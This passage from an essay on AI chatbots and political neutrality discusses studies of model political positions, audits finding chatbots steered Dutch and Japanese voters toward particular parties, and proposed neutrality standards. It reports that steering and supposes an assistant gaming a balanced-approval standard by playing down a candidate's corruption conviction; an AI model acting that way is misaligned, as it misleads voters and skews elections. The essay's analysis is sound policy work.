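*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that models from five countries, released over 2.8 years, converged on the same abstract political position, and concluded that a diverse market does not produce political diversity. The same models were more centrist on concrete questions, so this result is weak evidence about candidates. The voting-advice audits are better evidence. They found that competing chatbots steered Dutch voters toward the same two parties, and that models from three companies steered left-wing Japanese voters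 toward the Communist Party.

Competition also works only if voters compare assistants and notice the difference. Someone who never learns that an assistant left out a candidate has no reason to switch. But competition does protect against a government that pressures one company, because voters can still use another assistant.

### Is neutrality possible, or even desirable?

Brookings, citing a June 2025 study by Stanford researchers, calls true neutrality unattainable because training data contains biases, users bring their own political signals, and even a moderate position is a political one. The researchers suggest ways to approximate neutrality, such as refusing some questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labeling biased answers.

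The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is strong for opinions on abortion or taxes, but it does not apply equally to every duty. A list of candidates is either complete or not, and software can randomize the order of the names. Perfect neutrality is probably impossible in tone and emphasis, so a duty covering them would have to allow some deviation, just as an audit needs a noise floor.

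*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, under which people evaluate AI responses and neutrality depends on balanced approval. This gives auditors something to measure without requiring a perfectly impartial standpoint. But it has the same weakness as equal tone, because an assistant could win more balanced approval by playing down a candidate's corruption conviction if that candidate's supporters dislike an accurate answer.

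Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality is always desirable. They cite research in which training models to be truthful produced a left-leaning bias, which suggests that removing the bias could make models less truthful. This is a good reason to exempt factual accuracy from any duty of balance, but not to abandon the duties about which candidates an assistant names and in what order. An assistant can list every candidate in random order and still report that only one of them has a criminal conviction.
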